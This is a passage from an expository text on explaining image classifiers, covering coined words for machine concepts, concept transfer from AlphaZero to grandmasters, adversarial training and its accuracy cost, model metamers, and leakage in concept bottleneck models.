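A new word can be too specific or too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply again, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. A name for one list of 3,072 pixel weights is probably too specific, and "non-robust feature" is too general because it doesn't identify which pattern moved the score. Hewitt and colleagues add that a new word must be close enough to what its learners already know that they can master it with help.

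They also recommend new words to guard against wishful labelling. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". A label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that what the unit tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined. For the same reason, "whiskers-M" would be a more accurate name than "whiskers" for a detector that responds to the fine texture of whiskers, although the new name doesn't show how the detector's concept differs from ours.

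One objection is that existing language can already describe any machine concept, if necessary at length. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that long descriptions are hard to reuse and combine, whereas a word like "house" can be reused in "houseboat" and "courthouse". On this argument, new words are more a convenience than a necessity. People can understand the column pattern described earlier, the brightness of the odd columns minus that of the even ones, without a new word for it.

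Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen once machines outperform people, contrary to the objection that it will close by itself as models improve. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports some support for this expectation from a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy drops to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

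Hewitt and colleagues also cite adversarial examples as a reason the gap will remain, because they expect that people will not be able to reason about such examples. This counts against the hope that new words will cover non-robust features.

### New words in language models

Hewitt and colleagues tested their proposal on Gemma, a language model from Google. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and trained only its list, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One new word greatly increased how often Gemma met requests for long answers, which it had never done before. Another made its answers more varied.

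People use both words to tell a machine what they want, whereas an explanation has to convey information from the machine to people. A third word does this to some extent. Hewitt and colleagues trained it on answers that Gemma had rated highly. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. A person who reads both sets of answers can learn something about how Gemma rates answers, for example that it often gives refusals its lowest scores.

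In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma what its new words meant. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word they had trained on single-sentence answers. When they then asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request lowered the median length of answers from Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. They call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms.

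They trained seven new words in this way. On average, using one of these words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its default to the behaviour in the training examples. A long description based on the model's own account of the word moved it 83%, and the most common one-word synonym moved it only 25%. The example of "lack" shows that a word can control a model and still mislead readers.

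These experiments all concern text, as does *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), which develops the method as a way to control language models. An ordinary image classifier receives only pixels, so researchers can't add a new word to its input or ask it for a synonym. They have to find what to name inside the network, and people then have to learn the name.

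### Finding something to name

One way to find candidates is clustering, where the centre of each cluster is a possible concept. ACE clusters pieces of photographs. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), 48 people looked at pictures that strongly activated such candidates in InceptionV1, an image classifier. At all three network depths tested, they were good at picking out another picture that activated the candidate, but could not easily pick out the one that suppressed it. Learning a word from examples may therefore teach people what activates a feature but not what suppresses it.

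Candidates can also come from matrix factorisation, as in CRAFT and FACE, or from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. That dictionary can contain many more directions than the latent representation has dimensions, which suits networks that store features in superposition. But the autoencoder reproduces the representation only approximately, so naming every direction would still leave part of the representation unexplained.

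For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people annotated about 6,600 such directions from every layer of three vision transformers. They found the early and late layers easier to interpret than the middle ones, where some directions represented vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects. Words exist for these features, but few people would mention them when asked what is in a photograph.

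A direction in the earliest layer is harder to name. It responds to L-shaped corners, but only when they fit the grid of square patches into which the transformer divides the picture, not when they straddle several patches. "Corner" is therefore too broad, and an accurate name would have to refer to the grid, which isn't visible in the picture.

### Choosing the name

Many automatic methods name neurons using a fixed list of words, so they can assign an unexpected word but not one that isn't on the list. The method in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) records how strongly each neuron responds to a set of pictures, uses CLIP to score how well each listed word fits each picture, and looks for the word whose scores match the neuron's responses.

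A neuron's name also depends on the pictures used to choose it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) named 123 neurons of one scene classifier twice, using two collections of labelled photographs. Sixty of them received very different names. One was named "pool table" using the first collection and "horse" using the second. Such a neuron may respond to several things, or to something that neither name describes.

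A method can also show people pictures of a candidate concept and let them name it. In *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (2024), 19 machine-learning engineers looked at generated pictures and chose the concepts they thought a network used to recognise zebras. Most did not choose "running", although the network used it. Afterwards, 16 of the 19 said the explanations had given them new insights. The engineers already knew the word "running" but had not expected the network to use that concept. Some apparent gaps in vocabulary may have the same cause, and a new word would not help in those cases.

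### A visible feature without an everyday name

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a clearer case for a new name. Fifteen neurons in an early part of InceptionV1 respond when one side of a small region contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. Examples include the mesh of a microphone in front of a blurred background, and the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. The neurons also respond where the detail changes but no object ends, so "edge of an object" would be the wrong name.

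To check this description, the researchers generated pictures from random noise to activate each neuron as strongly as possible, and collected the photographs that activated it most. They also made artificial patterns, varying the angle of the boundary and the difference in detail between its two sides. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle.

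They then used matrix factorisation on the incoming connections to see how the network builds these detectors. This gave two components, one that responds to fine detail and one that responds to smooth areas. Each detector adds the first component and subtracts the second on one side of its region, and does the reverse on the other. In the next layer, the detectors mainly help find object boundaries. Similar neurons occur in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always about 30% of the way through the network.

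The name "high-low frequency detector" therefore describes something that several networks share. People can also see what it refers to, and photographers already call the look of an out-of-focus background "bokeh". But the name consists entirely of existing words, so its success fits the view that ordinary language is enough.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied a program that had taught itself to play better than any human. They represented a concept as a direction v in the program's latent space, and looked for directions with few non-zero entries that satisfy

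v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the latent representation of a position in the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred, and z⁻ is that of the corresponding position in an inferior sequence. A direction that meets this condition may represent something the plan was meant to bring about. For plans that may have been meant to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

They kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed the 27.1% of the rest that were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

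Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved chess puzzles based on some of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles before solving new ones. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
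| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for these gains and losses, so the result is less certain than they report. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, and call the study a proof of concept.

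The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without being given names for them. Schut and colleagues found it difficult to label the concepts without oversimplifying them. In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the opposing king, and later gives up its queen for a lasting advantage. Strong players know each element, but the combination goes against their usual principles. The study supports the claim that people can learn machine concepts, but it provides no evidence that new words help them do so.

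Chess also differs from image classification in ways that make teaching easier. AlphaZero's concept is an unfamiliar relation between pieces a grandmaster can already see, whereas a non-robust pattern may be too faint to see. A chess plan has a purpose, and a player can follow the moves to find out why it works. There may be nothing to understand about a faint pattern in cat photographs except that it predicts the label.

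Schut and colleagues could discard any concept that was hard to teach, because they wanted to add to what chess players know. But a faithful explanation of a classifier's decision has to include whatever affected the decision, even if it is hard to teach.

*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, by Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, comes closer to image classification. It used a convolutional network to discover differences between men's and women's eyes in retinal photographs, then trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise them. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, or than 31 non-experts, at telling male eyes from female ones. After training, their performance rose by 2.63 standard deviations. The differences included longer blood vessels with more branches in male eyes, which people can see once they know what to look for. Like the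 chess study, this one shows that experts can overlook a useful visible pattern for years, but it doesn't show that they can learn to see an invisible one.

### Three tests for a new word

A new word that is to explain a classifier should pass three tests:

1. It refers to the same thing each time.
2. People can pick out instances of it in new pictures.
3. People who know it predict the classifier's answers better than they did before.

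In vision models, researchers have studied the second test most. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps showing where, and a synthetic picture made to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. Others described the feature in their own words.

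Scores were on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible click. The median was 86 for an ordinary transformer trained with class labels and 71 for DINOv2, a more recent model of similar size trained without labels. People agreed least about what DINOv2's features were, yet they were more confident in their descriptions of those features than of any other model's. Feeling confident that one understands a feature is therefore a poor substitute for the second test.

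All four recent general-purpose models scored below the ordinary transformer of similar size, so better models are not automatically easier to understand. But across the six models, Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between accuracy and how well people understood the features, so the results don't show that more accurate models are harder to understand either. Features active in small, compact areas were easier to locate than diffuse ones.

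Like the tests of ACE's groups, this experiment cannot show what a feature responds to within the right area.

High-low frequency detectors pass the first test and would probably pass the second, since people can see where busy detail gives way to blur. The third is doubtful, because these neurons provide early evidence about boundaries, and knowing that a photograph contains such a transition barely helps to predict whether the classifier will answer "cat" or "dog". The name helps to explain a step in the computation but not the final decision. The retinal features are more promising because they bear directly on the answer. But Delavari and colleagues tested whether the ophthalmologists could identify sex correctly, not whether they could predict the network's answers, including its mistakes.

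A word for a non-robust pattern that people can see only when it is magnified, however, passes only the first test. In the earlier invented classifier with the score 2.2r + 4n, r stands for the ears and n for a faint pattern in 400 pixels. Suppose researchers call the pattern "grain" and say that a picture has cat grain when n is positive and dog grain when n is negative. The formula for n defines the word, so it passes the first test, but it fails the second for anyone who has only the photograph.

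Whether "grain" passes the third test depends on what the reader can measure:

| What the reader uses to predict the answer | Ordinary pictures | Shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ears | 90% | 17% |
| Grain, measured by a program | 98% | 95% |
| Grain, judged by eye and right 52% of the time | 52% | 52% |

The shifted pictures are those from the earlier attack on the 400 pixels. With a measuring program, knowing about grain improves predictions a great deal, and most of all where the ears mislead. Without one, a reader who tries to judge grain by eye does much worse on ordinary pictures than someone who looks only at the ears. (The 52% is borrowed from the rate at which people detected the smallest changes in forced-choice experiments.)

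The word could still help that reader more generally. If the engineer in the earlier camera example had known about grain, they would have had an obvious reason to suspect the camera's processing. But the word might not help with another classifier, because networks seem to differ in their non-robust features.

Interference among thousands of features is even harder to name. In an earlier invented example, a hundred features such as sails and bricks each became slightly more active and together produced a false dog-nose reading. A word for that exact combination would be like the word for the position of the chairs, because the next attack could use a different combination. Naming every pair of features that might interfere would require an enormous vocabulary. The dictionaries that Colin and colleagues used for most of their models had 7,680 directions, or about 29 million pairs.

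One could instead give the total a name, such as "dog-nose interference", and report it as a number. Within one network, a formula would define the term, and its value would help predict the dog score. But pictures with a high value need not look alike, so nobody could learn to recognise it by eye. The formula also requires a list of the network's true features and their overlaps, which nobody has for a real classifier.

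### Words that need an instrument

People often use instruments to decide whether a word applies. A biologist who recognises a dividing cell under a microscope is surely using a visual concept, although the cell is invisible without the lens, because the microscope produces an image in which the biologist can see that the cell is dividing. Someone who takes a patient's temperature with a thermometer is not using a visual concept, because they read a number instead of recognising the temperature from how the patient looks.

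A word for a non-robust pattern could name either a visual concept or a measured quantity. If a program amplified grain until people could recognise it reliably, "cat grain" would be a visual concept that applies to the amplified picture. If the program instead displayed "n = +1.8", the word would name a measured quantity. A complicated pattern might still look like noise after amplification, in which case the word could only name a measured quantity. Either way, people could not check whether the word applied by looking at the original photograph.

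The instrument should also be independent of the classifier. If the only way to tell whether a picture has cat grain is to read a number from inside the network, then "it answered 'cat' because of the cat grain" describes an intermediate result of the computation, and nobody without the network can use the word to describe the picture. A formula that anyone can apply to the pixels avoids this problem. The formula should still respond to the changes that fool the classifier, because otherwise it would measure something other than what the classifier detects.

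Sometimes people need an instrument only while they are learning. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used robust networks to strengthen the features of the correct category in training pictures, and to estimate how hard each picture would be for people to recognise, which guided the choice of pictures. This improved people's later accuracy at classifying natural images, tissue samples and pictures of skin lesions. If the features are visible but easy to overlook, a learner might come to manage without the enhancement. If a pattern is too faint for the eye, enhanced examples can show what it looks like, but the learner will still need the instrument for every new picture.

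### How many concepts people can use

Even familiar words become hard to use when an explanation contains too many of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 people either explanations that added up the contributions of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example pictures for each class. People in the concept groups marked which concepts were present in a photograph, and then all the participants chose which of four classes the classifier had predicted.

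| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The prediction figures for the concept explanations come from adding up the concepts people marked. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct concepts led to the classifier's answer, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The explanations lost about a third of their predictive value because people misjudged whether ordinary things such as lamps and cushions were present. People would probably make more mistakes with new words for unfamiliar patterns.

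When asked how many concepts they wanted, 82% of the participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32. This is not a sharp limit on what people can do, because participants predicted about as accurately with 32 concepts as with 8. They also had little experience with machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

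The limit applies to a single explanation, not to a person's whole vocabulary. Birdwatchers know hundreds of species but need only a few names for any one photograph. New words could work the same way if each decision depended on only a few features. But when Colin and colleagues took the three most important features for each of 559 pictures, they got between 500 and 1,300 different features per model. Ordinary words would do for many of these, but a reader would still have to learn which word goes with which feature, and learn a new list for each model.

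## Changing the classifier so that human concepts suffice

Developers can change the classifier to fit the words readers already have, instead of giving readers new ones. The changed classifier would no longer use non-robust features, so premise 1 would be false of it. Ilyas and colleagues recommended this remedy when they called for "human priors" in training, meaning preferences for some features over others that don't come from the training data.

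### Training on the worst permitted change

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss L(x, y) measures how far the network's answer for picture x is from the correct label y. Adversarial training instead minimises

E[ max L(x + δ, y) ]

The maximum is over all permitted changes δ, so each picture contributes the highest loss that any permitted change can produce. In practice, a program searches for this change by taking a few small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, which keeps its original label.

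We can calculate the effect for the earlier invented classifier, whose score is 2.2r + 4n, where r stands for the ears and n for a faint pattern in 400 pixels that averages +2 for cats and −2 for dogs. If the adversary may change each pixel by 0.05, n can move by 1. Cats then average only +1 on their worst copies, and the best weight for the pattern under the usual logistic loss falls from 4 to 2. If the limit is 0.1 per pixel, the cats' average drops to 0 and the pattern is no longer worth using.

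| Permitted change per pixel | Score after training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Decisions that flipping the ears would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2r + 4n | 98.8% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 2.2r + 2n | 98.1% | 18% |
| 0.1 or more | 2.2r | 90% | 100% |

In the last row, the explanation "it goes by the ears" is exactly true, but accuracy falls by almost 9 percentage points. In the middle row, the explanation is still false, because the hidden pattern contributes 4 points to a typical cat's score and the ears contribute 2.2. Adversarial training therefore makes premise 1 false only if the permitted changes are large enough to cancel the hidden pattern.

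### Two clouds of points

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a case simple enough for proofs. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the picture x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. Training estimates μ and Σ from the data, and the classifier then outputs the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the numbers in x vary independently, each gets a weight equal to its mean divided by its variance, so a number that varies little can get a large weight.

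This classifier in effect measures changes in standard deviations, while the adversary is limited by the ordinary length of the change. In a direction where the data vary little, a short change covers many standard deviations. Such a direction is a non-robust feature in this model. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, the adversary can do the least damage when the variance is the same in every direction.

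Robust training still learns the correct mean, but it replaces Σ with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

Here I is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. When there is no adversary, 1/λ is 0 and the formula returns Σ. As the permitted change gets larger, 1/λ grows, though the theorem only covers changes up to a certain size. The learned distance combines the data's geometry with the ordinary length that people chose to measure the adversary's changes.

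For example, let the average cat be at (2, 0.5) and the average dog at (−2, −0.5), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within each class. The two numbers are equally informative. Setting 1/λ to 1 for illustration raises the variances the classifier assumes from 4 and 0.25 to 5.83 and 1.64:

| | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.5 and 2 | 0.34 and 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 92.1% | 88.4% |
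| Shortest change that flips the average cat | 0.97 | 1.83 |
| Angle between gradient and class difference | 62° | 28° |

The gradient is the direction of change that raises the cat score fastest. For this classifier, it is the list of weights. After standard training, it points mostly along the second number, although the average cat and dog differ mainly in the first. Robust training turns it towards the line from the average dog to the average cat. Researchers had already observed that the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people, and this may be why. The theorem concerns the worst case over possible class means, so it doesn't guarantee better alignment for every pair of classes.

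Robust training has to reduce accuracy in this model because standard training already finds the most accurate classifier. But Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and standard training still finds a fragile one. Some of the accuracy that robust networks lose may therefore be recoverable.

The human prior here is only a distance measure. It specifies that small changes to an image shouldn't affect the classifier's output, and contains nothing about whiskers or ears.

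### More readable features and what they cost

By 2019, researchers could make a robust network's features visible by altering a picture to activate one feature as strongly as possible. With ordinary networks, the result was rarely recognisable. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), Singla, Nushi and colleagues tested how well people understood such features. They showed 312 online workers 1,200 visualisations of features from a robust ResNet-50. Each visualisation combined the photographs that activated the feature most, heat maps and altered pictures.

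More than 800 of the visualisations had average ratings above 3 for both ease of understanding and the workers' confidence in their descriptions. In a separate study, 14 machine-learning practitioners each looked at features behind two groups of mistakes, and four could not describe the features in one group. One difficulty was that some features stood for several things, such as sky and wires. The ratings show that many robust features are readable, but they do not show how much robustness contributed, because the workers did not rate an ordinary network's features for comparison.

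Robustness still reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The table gives the average gap to an ordinary network of the same or a related design, with limits on each colour value in steps out of 255:

| Pictures and permitted change | Robust models | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 |
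| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per colour value | 98 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per colour value | 30 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per colour value | 38 | 17.5 |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. About half of the comparisons use an ordinary network of a related design, because nobody had published the accuracy of one with exactly the same design. On ImageNet, the designs matched exactly in every comparison.

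The most robust ImageNet model in the comparison classified 62.1% of pictures correctly under attack. On ordinary pictures it reached 78.8%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary classifier. This loss of accuracy has been shrinking, as the average accuracy of new robust ImageNet models on ordinary pictures rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, the last year covered.

### Pictures that people can't recognise

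Adversarial examples show that a network responds to differences people can't see. A network can also ignore differences that people do see, and adversarial training doesn't directly address this. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded the numbers a network produced at one stage when it processed a photograph. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until the network produced almost the same numbers at that stage. The resulting picture, which they call a model metamer, also matches the photograph at every later stage, so the network gives both pictures the same class.

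In each experiment, about 20 people sorted metamers into 16 categories. When the metamers were made from the last stages of ordinary networks, people did little better than guessing, and many of the metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels.

Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise in every case. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. But people still recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural photographs, even though choosing among only 16 categories makes the task easier. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of an older network, AlexNet, which were about equally robust, and found that one had much more recognisable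 metamers.

Metamers are a problem for any explanation computed from the latent representation. If a photograph of a cat and a noise-like metamer have nearly the same representation, the explanation will list nearly the same whiskers, ears and fur for both. For the metamer, that list matches what the network computes but not what a person sees in the image. The direction named "whiskers" therefore responds to something that whiskers share with certain patterns of noise.

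Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four recent robust ImageNet classifiers on pictures that people can recognise. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the classifiers disagree, with one favouring "lion", for example, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

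The experiment's design guarantees part of this result. Exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with each human answer, so the four classifiers must average 50% agreement. One could still have agreed with people far more often than the others, but none did. The results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these models did not agree with people more often.

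These pictures were artificial, and disagreement is probably rarer on ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a classifier only on pictures very close to natural ones. A person who has the concept of a lion can also apply it to a drawing or a strange computer-generated picture.

### Explaining the replacement

Retraining also changes what the explanation is about. Singla and colleagues used their robust network to study the mistakes of an ordinary ResNet-50. The ordinary network misclassified 31% of pictures labelled "purse", but 42% of those in which the robust network's buckle feature was weak. An engineer could, for instance, collect more pictures of purses without buckles. But Singla and colleagues describe such features as attributes of the data, which the ordinary network may not itself represent. It may respond to buckles or to something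 that usually accompanies them.

An explanation of the new classifier may be enough for a hospital that plans to replace its old one anyway, but a patient can't learn from it why the old classifier reached its decision last year. The retrained network may use different features and, as the work on superposition found, may also pack them together differently.

### Predicting the concepts first

Adversarial training discourages some features without specifying which ones to use instead. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) presents a stricter design in which people choose the features. A concept encoder predicts the concepts on a fixed list, and a label predictor computes the class from those predictions alone. One of the original tasks was to tell 200 bird species apart using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.

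Developers can train the encoder and the label predictor in three ways. They can train the two independently, using the correct concept labels as the label predictor's input. They can train the encoder first and then train the label predictor on its output. Or they can train both at once to minimise a weighted sum of concept errors and class errors. If a user corrects a concept that the encoder got wrong, the label predictor recomputes the class.

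If the label predictor only multiplies and adds, the class score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a fixed starting value. This seems to make Premise 1 false by construction, but the encoder is an ordinary neural network and may use non-robust patterns to decide whether a concept is present. An explanation that cites "pointy ears" would then be faithful to the label predictor but misleading about what the encoder detected.

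There is evidence that encoders do use more than the named concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) used heat maps to show that an encoder can predict a concept accurately without relying only on the part of the picture that the concept describes. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), heat maps highlighted the bird's eye for several different concepts. For some pictures, the encoder also correctly predicted a concept that wasn't visible.

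The bird data invite this, because all training pictures of one species have the same concept labels, whether or not the wing or beak is in view. An encoder can only predict the colour of a hidden wing from other signs of the species. (Heat maps are themselves explanations and may be unfaithful, but a hidden wing can't be the evidence in any case.)

Readers may also disagree about how good the resulting explanations are. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) asked three people per comparison which of two bottleneck models explained its answer better. All three agreed on 31.4% of 900 comparisons. If they had chosen randomly among "first", "second" and "tie", they would have agreed on about 11%.

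### Information hidden in graded scores

The encoder usually outputs a graded score, such as 0.95 for "pointy ears", rather than a yes or no. The exact value can carry information unrelated to ears. Researchers call this leakage, which is different from the leakage of robust features into relabelled training sets.

Suppose an encoder for the invented cats and dogs gives scores like these:

| | Cat-like pattern (n above 0) | Dog-like pattern (n below 0) |
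|---|---|---|
| Pointy ears | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Floppy ears | 0.15 | 0.05 |

If scores above 0.5 count as "pointy", the encoder is right about the ears every time. But a flexible label predictor can learn to output "cat" for 0.95 and 0.15 and "dog" for 0.85 and 0.05. Its output then doesn't depend on the ears, and it is right 97.7% of the time, compared with 90% for a classifier that uses them. If an adversary reverses the faint pattern in a picture of a pointy-eared cat, the score falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The explanation still lists pointy ears, but the label changes to "dog".

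*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports an experiment with concepts deliberately chosen to be uninformative about the class. Models with graded concept scores were still highly accurate, so information about the class must have leaked through the scores. When the researchers rounded the scores to 0 or 1, accuracy dropped to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts.

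Rounding would stop the leak in the invented example, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the scores take. With many concepts, for example, an encoder could pass on extra information through which concepts it gets wrong.

One way to measure leakage is to compare the model's accuracy with the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts any surplus as leakage, which would be 7.7 percentage points in the invented example. A model that leaks but also gets many concepts wrong could show no surplus. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare amounts of information instead. Their measure of leakage about the class is based on

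I(predicted concept; class) − I(true concept; class)

where I is the mutual information, the amount one quantity reveals about another. One bit is enough to settle whether an animal is a cat or a dog. The true ears provide 0.53 bits and the leaky score 0.90, so the leakage is 0.37 bits.

Low leakage doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found the least leakage in an energy-based model, at 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for the standard bottleneck. Its leakage is so low because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so information doesn't have to leak through them.

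Leakage may also be why ELUDE, using the attributes people had marked, could match only 29.4% of the answers from a bottleneck model that classifies birds. But leakage may not be inevitable. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits how much information the concept scores can carry about the picture, and reports much less leakage with no loss of accuracy.

### A channel for everything else

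A strict bottleneck can only be as good as its list of concepts. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained several designs with full and shortened concept lists, on the bird photographs and on pictures of 50 kinds of animal. The strict model in the table rounds its concept predictions to yes or no. The last row shows how well a simple classifier does when given the correct concept labels.

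| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Strict bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Bottleneck with remainder channel | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Correct concept labels | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

With full concept lists, the strict bottleneck loses almost no accuracy, but these lists are unusually favourable because the correct labels identify every species perfectly. With short lists, it loses 17 points on the birds and 24 on the animals. On the birds, the 22 concepts would support 84.9% accuracy if the encoder recognised them all, so part of the loss comes from the encoder's mistakes rather than from missing concepts.

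The remainder channel adds 20 unnamed yes-or-no variables, which the label predictor receives along with the concepts. On the animal images, with nine concepts, this restores nearly all the lost accuracy. It also raises accuracy well above the 76.2% possible from the correct concept labels alone, so many of the model's correct answers must depend on information outside the nine concepts.

A remainder can also make a user's corrections ineffective. If someone corrects "floppy ears" to "pointy ears" but the unnamed variables still indicate a dog, the model may keep answering "dog". Marcou and colleagues therefore let the model learn how the concepts and the unnamed variables vary together. When a user corrects a concept, the expected value of an unnamed variable moves by

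(covariance with the concept / variance of the concept) × size of the correction

For example, with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, raising the ear score by 3 raises the unnamed variable by 1.5. When several concepts are corrected at once, matrices replace the covariance and variance. Training also penalizes wrong answers that remain after all the concepts are set to their correct values. In a test with 500 unnamed variables, correcting the concepts raised the model's accuracy substantially with this penalty but hardly changed it without the penalty.

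These measures give the named concepts more influence, but the class score is still the sum of their contributions and a remainder. The remainder's size, its contents and how much an attack could change it are open questions, as they were for the original classifier.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is acceptable. On the bird dataset with 22 concepts, a model with 500 unnamed variables reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a bottleneck without leakage. It recognised the concepts about equally well and responded better to corrections. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that no model can fully explain its predictions when the list of concepts is incomplete, so a partial explanation from an accurate model is more useful than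 one from a much less accurate model.

The last step conflates what makes a bird a wren with why the model labels it a wren. A strict bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain the former. But it can show every concept its label predictor used to arrive at "wren", whether or not that label is correct, which a model with 500 unnamed variables can't do.

The comparison of the five largest weights is also weak evidence that the two models classify images in the same way. Hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones, just as 400 faint pixels outweighed the ears in the invented classifier. The model with unnamed variables is almost 26 points more accurate than the strict one, although both recognise the named concepts about equally well. The unnamed variables probably account for most of that difference, and so determine many of that model's answers.
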